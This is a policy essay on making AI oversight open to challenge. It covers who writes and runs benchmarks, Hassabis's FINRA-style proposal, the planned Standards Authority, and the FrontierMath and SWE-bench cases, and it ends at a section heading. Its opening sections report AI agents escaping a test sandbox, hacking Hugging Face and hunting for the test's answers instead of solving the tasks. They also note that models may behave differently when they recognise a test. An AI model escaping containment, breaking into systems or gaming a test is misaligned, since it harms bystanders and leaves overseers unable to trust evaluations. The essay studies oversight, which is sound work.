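# Making the oversight of AI developers open to challenge: independent testing, opposition, exit and who writes the benchmark

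## What it means for AI oversight to be open to challenge

Oversight of AI developers means checking whether companies build and release AI systems safely. Much of it relies on tests. A model that shows skill at hacking or biology may get extra safeguards or a later release date. For now the companies run most of these tests on their own models. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described in November 2026 how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each rely on an in-house framework. All three are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. When they release a new model, they often publish some of the results in a report called a "system card". The evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* complained that no common standard governs what goes into such reports,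 and the reports can give few details of how a company reached its results. External auditing is newer. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed at a White House meeting in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The public learns about failures mostly when a company decides to talk about them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have found these break-ins or required Anthropic to report them. Both campaign for a system of licensed outside verifiers, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but they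 seem to be right on this point.

Anthropic had searched its records because of an incident at OpenAI in July, which also prompted most of the current proposals. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an agent finds and exploits software flaws. The agents escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators believe the agent had inferred that the site might store the test's reference solutions and looked for those instead of solving the task. The only customer content it reached was five datasets with apparent links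 to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) published its own account on 21 July.

Afterwards, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to analyse how the agents had behaved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that their researchers had six days on site and so much material that they handed a large part of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human researcher's. Basic facts remain in dispute. Freedman and Hadfield write that OpenAI says it noticed the suspicious activity, as Hugging Face did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company learned of the attack from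 Hugging Face, days late. California also alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told state investigators of more than 80. The public has nowhere to check which figure is right. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation, that the company answered subpoenas largely with material already public. No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

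### Contesting a decision and contesting an arrangement

Contestability means that people outside an oversight scheme can check, challenge and change its decisions. The power to change them matters most, because a company that collects comments and then carries on as planned has only consulted people. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, likewise reserve the word for systems that both permit challenge and respond to it. They take the idea from two sources in democratic theory. The political scientist Robert Dahl used it to measure how far people in office face real opposition, while the philosopher Philip Pettit used it to mean that citizens can dispute a decision between elections, through courts or an ombudsman. In both versions, the prospect of a challenge is enough to keep those in power attentive.

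By this standard, the public-input exercises AI companies have run look weak. Anthropic once recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models, and Meta has piloted citizen assemblies. Cohen and Suzor object that in such exercises the company picks the question and keeps the right to judge which answers are feasible.

In writing on AI, "contestability" has often referred more narrowly to people challenging decisions that software makes about them. If a bank's software alone decides to refuse someone a loan, for example, Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, can give the applicant a right to have a human step in, to state a view and to contest the outcome. Australia's government proposed a similar principle in 2019, and *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 of the public submissions that followed.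 The submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but they agreed that it exists to protect individuals and expected much the same process as for challenging a human official's decision.

That model fits the loan because the refusal happens on a specific date, affects a specific person and can be reversed by someone. A frontier developer's choice of how to test an AI model has no equivalent of the loan applicant. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and had nothing to appeal against until the agents were already in its servers. In such a case, the standing arrangement has to be open to challenge, including who tests, which test they use and what follows from the score.

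Individual appeals do not add up to a challenge of that kind either. Cohen and Suzor observe that complaint procedures handle people one at a time and do little to help them act together. Group lawsuits need a recognised legal claim and proof of who caused what. Some countries also require a concrete injury, which rules out most suits over harm that has not yet happened. More fundamentally, a court can enforce a limit on AI only after somebody has set one. California's case fits this pattern, since the state sued after the damage and bases its claims on the broad laws of public nuisance and unfair competition.

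### Cohen and Suzor's three requirements

Cohen and Suzor argue that an arrangement is contestable only if people are able to organise. They have to discover that they share a complaint, pool money and expertise, and press the complaint together. Formal routes help when they cover rule-making as well as complaints, and when groups qualify for them by objective criteria instead of by invitation. For example, a standards body could give its members the right to publish dissents. Several routes work better than one. The errors and illegality of "robodebt", an Australian government scheme that automated the recovery of money from welfare recipients, came to light through a whistle-blower, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and a Royal Commission.

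The next requirement is a separation of powers, in which different bodies set the limits, check compliance and enforce them. Each must be independent enough to do its job and open to checks by the others. OpenAI's history shows how this can fail. In late 2023 the nonprofit board that formally controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then gave way when staff and investors demanded his return. In Cohen and Suzor's reading, a body with an outright power of removal has no formal reason to explain itself, and the dismissal looked arbitrary from outside because this board never gave its reasons clearly. Overseers can also lose their posts. Google dismantled its AI ethics board, and Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner. Cohen and Suzor would protect overseers by requiring their posts in statute and by setting rules against conflicts of interest.

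Neither requirement achieves much without independent information. Even a group with good lawyers and a sympathetic regulator can do little if the developer is the only source of information about what its systems did. Cohen and Suzor concede that some self-reporting is unavoidable, since even bank regulators rely on the banks' own models. They also want other sources: auditors who rotate and sell the client no other services, published audit reports, incident databases to which the public can contribute, and something like freedom-of-information requests addressed to companies. Any of these might have narrowed the gap between 27 incidents and 80.

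Cohen and Suzor built this framework from political theory and cases in other industries. They do not claim that any AI scheme has met all three conditions, and they call for experiments. They wrote before test scores had become so central, and they say little about how a test can go wrong.

### What a test is made of

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can break into computer systems. Somebody writes 100 tasks, each a program with a hidden flaw, and a scoring rule that gives one point for every flaw the model exploits within two hours. The tasks and the rule together make a benchmark. If the law delays the release of any model that scores 50 or more, this is a decisive benchmark, because the score has a consequence. The developer whose model is tested is a contestant with an interest in the score.

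If the 100 tasks are on the internet, the model's training data may have included the solutions, and a high score could reflect memorization. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions the writer keeps from developers. The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and memory and records its answers. The same model might score 44 with a bare harness and 57 with one that lets it keep notes between attempts, so changing the harness could be enough to delay its release. A third-party evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that runs such tests or inspects the company's safety practices.

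ExploitGym shows that keeping test questions out of training is not enough, because an agent that can reach the internet can look for the answers during the test. If OpenAI's agents had brought solutions back unnoticed, the score would have overstated their skill, and someone who saw only the score could not have known. Even a result obtained without cheating is limited evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to be sure results mean much outside the test setting, and evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently when they do.

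### Four safeguards and the failures they catch

Independent measurement means that someone other than the developer runs the test or inspects the records. It catches results that are wrong, flattering or missing. Most proposals since July focus on independent measurement. They include embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, and the industry standards body that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

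Independent testing is not enough by itself. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, and METR is more candid about this than most. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Oversight therefore also needs opposition, which is organised challenge by people with the information, standing and protection to make it. Opponents can expose evaluators who have grown too close to their clients and draw attention to accurate findings that nobody has acted on.

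An exit right is a legally enforceable ability to leave a provider and take one's data and work along. It is meant for cases where a developer hears criticism but can ignore it because its customers are stuck. Cohen and Suzor do not include exit among their requirements; they treat public challenge as the alternative to leaving. The two probably work better together, since a developer has more reason to heed a complaint from a customer who can leave. But exit does not help a bystander like Hugging Face.

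Having someone other than the developer write the benchmark guards against a subtler failure, in which the test is biased even though everyone measures honestly. A developer that writes the decisive benchmark can choose, even unintentionally, tasks that favor its own models or expose a rival's weaknesses. An independent evaluator who runs that benchmark faithfully will then reproduce the bias. In the July investigation, OpenAI similarly set the scope for the outside researchers. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. Yet OpenAI had missed warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public learned of those signs from OpenAI's own technical report.

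### The case against contestability

Contestability takes time. Cohen and Suzor accept that separated powers act as a brake, but they point to Uber, where a founder with few checks on him brought fast growth and then a run of scandals. One company's record does not settle the question for AI. Evaluators are short of time even when nobody disputes their results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, said publicly that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, while under a voluntary standard in the field 20 or more are often needed. With an added period for objections, a model might wait months while the evidence goes stale. Hassabis wants testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", and a slow appeals process would conflict with the first two aims. A right to challenge findings can also work against safety, because it offers a way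 to restart a release that a finding of danger has stopped.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the disclosure that lets outsiders challenge a test can also do damage. Developers can train on a benchmark that anyone can inspect, and a full account of a model's weaknesses can help people exploit them. The columnist in Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* acknowledges the second danger and suggests that an independent reviewer decide what to withhold, while the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement stay on the record. Discussing trade secrets, Cohen and Suzor similarly note that governments keep secrets too, but under rules that the public can see and dispute. This approach seems workable for most of what a challenger needs, since a benchmark's questions can stay secret while its scoring rule, harness and author are disclosed.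 However, outsiders still cannot spot a faulty question themselves and have to trust somebody who has seen it.

A verdict that anyone can reopen is never final, yet both a company planning a launch and a regulator trying to stop one need an answer by a particular date. Cohen and Suzor want the meaning of the public interest to stay open to revision, which is sensible for rules but awkward for yes-or-no decisions. They would keep out vexatious challengers by setting objective criteria for who may bring a case, but this would do little about the frontier developer itself, which has the best lawyers and knows the model better than anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" in dealings with evaluators. A right of challenge equally open to everyone may end up serving mainly those companies.

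## Finding who holds each role in an oversight scheme

Whether a right of challenge helps anyone besides the developers depends on who else has power in the scheme. Someone designing or judging one should therefore begin by writing down who does each job. Seven questions cover most of it:

1. Who decides which developers the scheme covers?
2. Who writes the test?
3. Who runs it?
4. Who pays?
5. Who sits on the board?
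6. Who declares that a model has passed?
7. Who may object?

Each answer should be a specific organisation or office. "Independent experts" is too vague, since nobody can check whether an unnamed expert works for a developer.

The next step is to mark every role that a contestant holds or controls. A developer can control a role without holding it, by choosing who does the job, cutting off their income or withholding something they need, such as access to the model. In the July investigation, for example, METR and Redwood did the analysis, but OpenAI chose the dates they examined, so the analysts' role would get a mark.

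Roles without a holder need a mark too, because someone will eventually have to fill them. That may well be a developer, which has spare staff and an interest in seeing its product launched. If the scheme is due to change, for instance from voluntary to compulsory, each stage needs its own list. A mark means that a conflict of interest in that role could affect the result, not that anyone has abused the role.

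### Demis Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis was still chief executive of Google DeepMind when he published his plan on 14 July 2026. The Hugging Face break-in had ended the day before but was not yet public. Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the plan, and he called its hacking skills a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers. The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. Any model that reached the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was open or closed and whatever its country of origin. Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would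 look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety guardrails. They would revise the tests perhaps every three months.

Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the procedure had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Models below the threshold would be exempt in both phases.

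The table applies the seven questions to this plan. The details of the board's make-up come from Hassabis's interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which covers this point in more detail than his essay. The rest of the table comes from the essay.

| Role | Voluntary stage | Mandatory stage | Developers' hold on the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides who is covered | Standards body, through its benchmarks, but any developer can decline | Standards body | Strong at first |
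| Writes the test | Standards body, in consultation with frontier developers | Standards body; its own held-out tests come "eventually" | Shared, with no end date |
| Runs the test | Standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security | Same | Indirect, since they supply the model |
| Pays | "Likely mostly" industry | Same | Strong |
| Sits on the board | Independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members | Same | Minority of seats |
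| Declares a pass | Unassigned, presumably the standards body | Same | Unclear |
| May object | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unclear |

At the start, developers would hold or share four of the seven roles, and they could hinder the testers by handing over a model late. Two roles have no stated holder.

Hassabis intends the developers' role in writing tests to be temporary. However, he writes that mandatory testing could follow "quickly" once the procedure works, while the body would write its own held-out tests "eventually". The plan does not make either change depend on the other, so developers might for some time help write a test that the law requires them to pass.

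The benchmarks that define a frontier model deserve as much attention as the safety tests. Suppose the threshold is 70 points on a set of programming tasks. A company whose model scores 69 has no obligations to the body, while a rival whose model scores 71 faces a review and perhaps a delay. Replacing a few tasks could reverse their positions. Hassabis told Axios that he expects the frontier label to carry prestige. If it does, some developers will tune their models to exceed the threshold; otherwise, they will try to stay just below it.

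Several other powers are unassigned. Hassabis does not say who would appoint the board, which matters because its independence is the main check on the companies paying for it. He also does not say who would judge that the procedure had become reliable enough to make compulsory. The body could coordinate a slowdown in AI development "if deemed necessary", but he does not say who would decide that. A biologist who thought the biology test missed an obvious danger would have no one to complain to.

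### How FINRA works, and how much of it carries over

FINRA is a private, nonprofit organisation that writes and enforces rules of conduct for US brokerage firms. The firms fund it, largely through annual assessments, charges on trades and registration fees. They also elect some of the governors on its board, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA files its rule changes with the SEC, which can reject them, inspect FINRA's work and review its penalties. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm cannot avoid a strict rule by leaving.

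The funding carries over easily because AI companies can afford it, and so does a board with an independent majority. The supervisor is harder to replace. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a similar AI body under the SEC. Kahn's explanation is that no other federal agency has explicit power to delegate to and oversee self-regulatory organisations. That is not quite right, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association in much the same way. But both agencies specialise in financial markets, so either would need new staff to judge whether an AI test was any good.

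The number of paying members is a bigger difference. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, and few of them could hurt it by leaving. A voluntary body funded equally by five AI developers would lose a fifth of its budget if any one of them left. A compulsory fee would solve this, but it would need a law.

FINRA mostly checks whether brokers have followed existing rules. An AI standards body would have to invent its tests, replace them every few months and decide whether a product may go on sale. These tasks require more judgment, which gives a developer more room to influence the outcome.

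FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it used public information that others can check.

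### Reasons to involve the industry

Hassabis's best argument is that a body without the industry's money and knowledge would be too weak to test anything. Good testers are scarce, and frontier developers can pay them very well. Large-scale testing also takes a lot of computing power. He therefore wants "substantial" funding and expects most of it to come from the companies.

The government's recent record supports him. The director of the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Rules that strict about past employers would exclude many people who know how to test a frontier model.

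His other main argument is speed. Models improve quickly enough to make a test obsolete within months, but Congress had not passed any significant AI law and officials were improvising. Axios describes how an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. In a Bloomberg interview republished by the Los Angeles Times, Hassabis said such an "ad hoc" approach was not very sustainable in the longer term. A standing body with a published procedure, even one the companies paid for, would be easier to challenge than a private negotiation.

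Consulting developers can also make tests more accurate, because a developer knows which tools and instructions bring out its model's full ability. Testers who lack this knowledge may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

These seem to be good reasons to take the industry's money and listen to its engineers, but they are much weaker reasons to give developers influence over the final test. A compulsory fee would pay for the same staff and computing power without giving any payer a say over the questions.

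### Criticism of the plan

Much of the early support came from companies that the body would oversee. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan "thoughtful", and Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed it. Hassabis had discussed it with nearly every major AI developer before publishing, according to the Los Angeles Times. This was politically sensible, but it let the companies comment on the scheme before the public knew about it. Outside these companies, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred the idea to direct government regulation.

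Some critics reject self-regulation altogether. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner, quoted by Kahn, called it "not viable" and argued that it would necessarily create conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the proposal self-serving. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads research at the nonprofit LawZero, made a narrower objection that is more useful for designing an oversight scheme. He understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Such a roadmap would fill one of the gaps in the table, because it would have to specify who decides that the voluntary stage is over.

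Hassabis's own wording is that developers would submit models "up to 30 days" before release, which sets a maximum review period but no minimum. The four business days that SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model would satisfy it. Kahn gives the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a stricter requirement.

A review before release can also come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped while OpenAI was testing them internally, and a body that first sees a model shortly before launch cannot prevent such an accident. Kahn notes that a government building a powerful model for its own military has no need to sell it in the United States, so it could ignore the body. He concludes that FINRA might not be the best template for AI oversight but could be the closest thing the United States will get under the current administration.

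### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Developers went on to plan a version that gives them more control than Hassabis proposed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

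Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan as saying that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to the same people. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight but that a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. The Chinese journalist 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Most of what follows rests on The Information's unnamed sources, and other outlets have repeated their account without confirming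 it.

The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would also write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the companies' voluntary promises require in practice and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not agreed whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members wanted it to because they thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

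Several roles that Hassabis left open would go to the three companies, at least at the start. Their working group was choosing the leadership. For chief executive, it had considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden administration. For chair, it had considered former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR might want to qualify as an auditor, and Christiano's board seat formally ties him to a contestant. Both have possible conflicts of interest but also know the subject unusually well, which is the staffing problem that Hassabis described. 李 notes that the group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

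The Authority would also set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, 李 reports, but their models could come under the standards later if they reached the threshold. Some people in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to entry and leave rivals, especially open-source developers, with little part in writing the standards. The three founders would therefore be competitors with influence over both the threshold and the tests. Stan describes the plan as based on FINRA, but unlike FINRA, the Authority would have no compulsory membership and no public supervisor like the SEC that could overrule the founders. The companies had not said what the Authority could do to a developer that ignored it.

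No reliable source had confirmed by early December 2026 that the Authority had launched, so it is safest to treat it as a plan. All three companies attended the White House meeting of 3 December, but the commitments CNA lists from it apply to each company separately. They include a board committee to review the company's own compliance by 31 January 2027, and none involves a joint standards body. Unless the Authority starts very soon, the companies will have chosen the external auditors they promised to hire in December before it can say who is qualified.

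Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind in August and also became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). He plans to spend more time on policy. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he was at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to support AI principles that King Charles had initiated. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

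## Keeping the developer from writing the test that decides

If the Standards Authority launches as planned, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will help write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Writing a benchmark involves at least four decisions, and a developer that controls any of them can change which models pass.

Someone has to choose what a benchmark measures. A benchmark on hacking and biology, for example, cannot detect a model whose main danger is that it deceives its users. Someone then writes the items, meaning the tasks and their correct answers, and can make them harder or closer to what a particular model already does well. Someone also sets the weights, which fix how much each subject counts towards the total, and the threshold at which the total has consequences. Finally, someone has to retire the test once it is too easy for current models or experts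 have found too many faults in it. This decision gets the least attention, although a developer that controls it can escape a test by retiring it.

### How the weights can decide who is regulated

A hypothetical scheme regulates any model with a combined score of 58 or more. Model A scores 80 in cyber tasks and 40 in biology. Model B scores 50 in cyber tasks and 65 in biology.

| Weights (cyber/biology) | Model A | Model B | Regulated |
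|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60 | 57.5 | A only |
| 30/70 | 52 | 60.5 | B only |
| 46/54 | 58.4 | 58.1 | Both |

The models are the same in every row. The first two weightings are both easy to defend. Equal weights look neutral, while a heavier weight on biology makes sense to anyone who thinks a pandemic could kill more people than a cyberattack. B's developer could argue sincerely for the first and A's developer for the second. Moving the threshold also changes the result. With equal weights, a threshold of 57 catches both models and a threshold of 61 catches neither.

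One improvement is to regulate any model that reaches 60 in either subject instead of averaging the two scores, because a model's ignorance of biology does not make its hacking any less dangerous. That would cover both A and B, but someone would still have to set the two thresholds, and raising the one for biology to 70 would exempt B. Another precaution is to fix the weights and thresholds before anyone has scored the models they will apply to. The benefit is limited because developers can guess how their next models will perform from how their earlier ones did.

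Existing tests leave room for subtler choices. Guha, Zhang and colleagues, in *There is no free benchmark*, studied AI products for lawyers and identified six choices in designing a benchmark, including which products to test and how much to publish. They concluded that vendors have a reason to make each one in their own favor. When academics tested a Thomson Reuters legal research tool, it made things up in 33% of the queries. The company replied that it had found a 10% error rate in its own tests, but it did not release the questions, so nobody outside can tell why the figures differ. Another vendor, Paxton AI, advertised more than 94% accuracy on a dataset so easy that very simple word-counting programs get almost everything right.

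### Why company tests pass for standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, examine why policymakers accept evaluations designed by the companies that sell the models. These companies use the results in advertising and as evidence for or against regulation. Abdu and Jacobs think the companies can do this partly because people talk about AI evaluations as if they were technical standards, like those for food safety or medical devices.

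To set formal standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) follows voting rules, requires a balance of interests and has policies for handling opposing views. Manufacturers, buyers, users and regulators all take part. But an AI company can write an evaluation by itself and release it whenever it likes. In other industries, people usually agree on a standard first and then design an evaluation to check whether products meet it. In AI, the evaluation tends to come first and take the place of an agreed standard. Since there is also little agreement about which evaluations are good, a company can pick the ones that suit it.

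Abdu and Jacobs cite Dario Amodei, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that measurement needed funding. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation and for putting technical experts, many of whom work in the industry, at the centre of it. This seems a little harsh, because the science was immature and still is. Their essay also relies on public statements and the history of standards, so it cannot show how far company-written tests differ from tests written by others.

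Abdu and Jacobs also acknowledge flaws in formal standards. Powerful firms have pushed for complicated standards to keep competitors out, or steered the research behind a standard through funding and committee seats. From around the 1980s, small groups of firms also set up private consortia, which worked faster because they left out most other interests. The planned Standards Authority, with its three founders, looks more like one of these consortia than like ISO. Abdu and Jacobs want governments to ensure that agreed standards come before evaluations, and that somebody represents the public when experts write the standards or the evaluations.

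### FrontierMath: a developer pays for the test and owns it

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. At the end of that year OpenAI presented a new model, o3, that scored just over 25% on it, while earlier models had managed less than 2%. OpenAI had paid for the test, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch not to disclose this until it unveiled o3.

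The details came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians writing the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see every problem and every solution, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved. Epoch admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and said it should have been more open with them.

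Epoch had offered two reassurances about the score. In its reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that exposed the arrangement, Epoch mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. The other reassurance was the set of 50 problems with hidden solutions, but *bruce's shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this set did not exist yet. Even when complete, it would offer only partial protection, since a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them.

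Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, conclude that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This goes too far, because Epoch ran its own tests and had good reason to protect its reputation, and nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Their criticism is still partly fair, because outsiders had to trust an unwritten promise between OpenAI and Epoch, a contractor it was paying, and OpenAI's rivals had no comparable access to the problems.

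Epoch promised to disclose funding and data access from the start in future, and it contacted the mathematicians individually. OpenAI commissioned another set of even harder problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published with a major correction of the test in June 2026, still carries a notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. About a year and a half after the complaint, the public knew much more about the arrangement, but OpenAI still had its special access.

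### SWE-bench: a developer endorses a test and then withdraws it

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix faults in real software projects. OpenAI thought some of the tasks were unfair, so it hired engineers to check 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Other developers then reported their scores on this version when they released new models.

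On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because many tasks were faulty and models had seen some of the answers in training. It urged other developers to stop as well and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that around 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken.

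OpenAI seems to have been right about the faults. It explained how it had checked the tasks, and it found leaked answers in its own models and in Anthropic's and Google's. Epoch AI also rates the test as "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch has taken money from OpenAI for FrontierMath, but it has no model of its own competing for the top score.

Still, OpenAI was deciding which tasks to check and when everyone should stop using a benchmark that scored its own models. In February, it examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. Such a sample will mostly turn up errors that make scores too low, because models tend to pass tasks that are marked too leniently. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro did look for lenient marking.

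No law used SWE-bench Verified as a trigger, so OpenAI's withdrawal did not release any company from a legal duty. But the best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026. If a law had required an outside review of every model scoring 80% or more, and OpenAI could have retired the test by itself, the requirement would have disappeared just as it began to apply. This scenario is not entirely far-fetched, since OpenAI says that evaluation results inform its own decisions about safety and release.

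### Measures that developers write about themselves

Some of the most important questions are about work that happens only inside AI companies. One is how much AI is speeding up AI development, which matters because very rapid progress could leave regulators and the companies themselves little time to react. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that public benchmarks cannot answer this question and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies.

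Anthropic followed this in September with an R&D Automation Index. According to its post on measuring the pace of AI development, its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's work, the figure is too high. The upward trend could still be real if the bias stayed constant, but an outsider would need the underlying records to check.

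Outside reviewers can challenge a developer's choice of what to measure as well as its evidence, as an earlier case shows. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a survey as part of its evidence on the risks of automated research. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR doubted this evidence because its own research had found that people answering such surveys are often poorly calibrated. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it. A better survey would not have resolved this second criticism, which concerns what Anthropic chose to measure.

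OpenAI made even more of the decisions itself in the case of its "automated research intern". It set the goal of building one the previous autumn and announced in September that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported the milestone using the company's definition. It is normal for a company to define and measure its own targets, and this does no great harm as long as nothing depends on the result.

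However, regulation may soon depend on this figure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for mandatory safety rules at about the same time because of the dangers of faster progress. A rule might well apply once AI does a certain share of a company's research. A developer now has reason to report a high share, which impresses investors and recruits, but such a rule would give it reason to report a low one. It could do either by changing what counts as "leading" a project or as a "well-defined" task.

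### Test writers with ties to a developer

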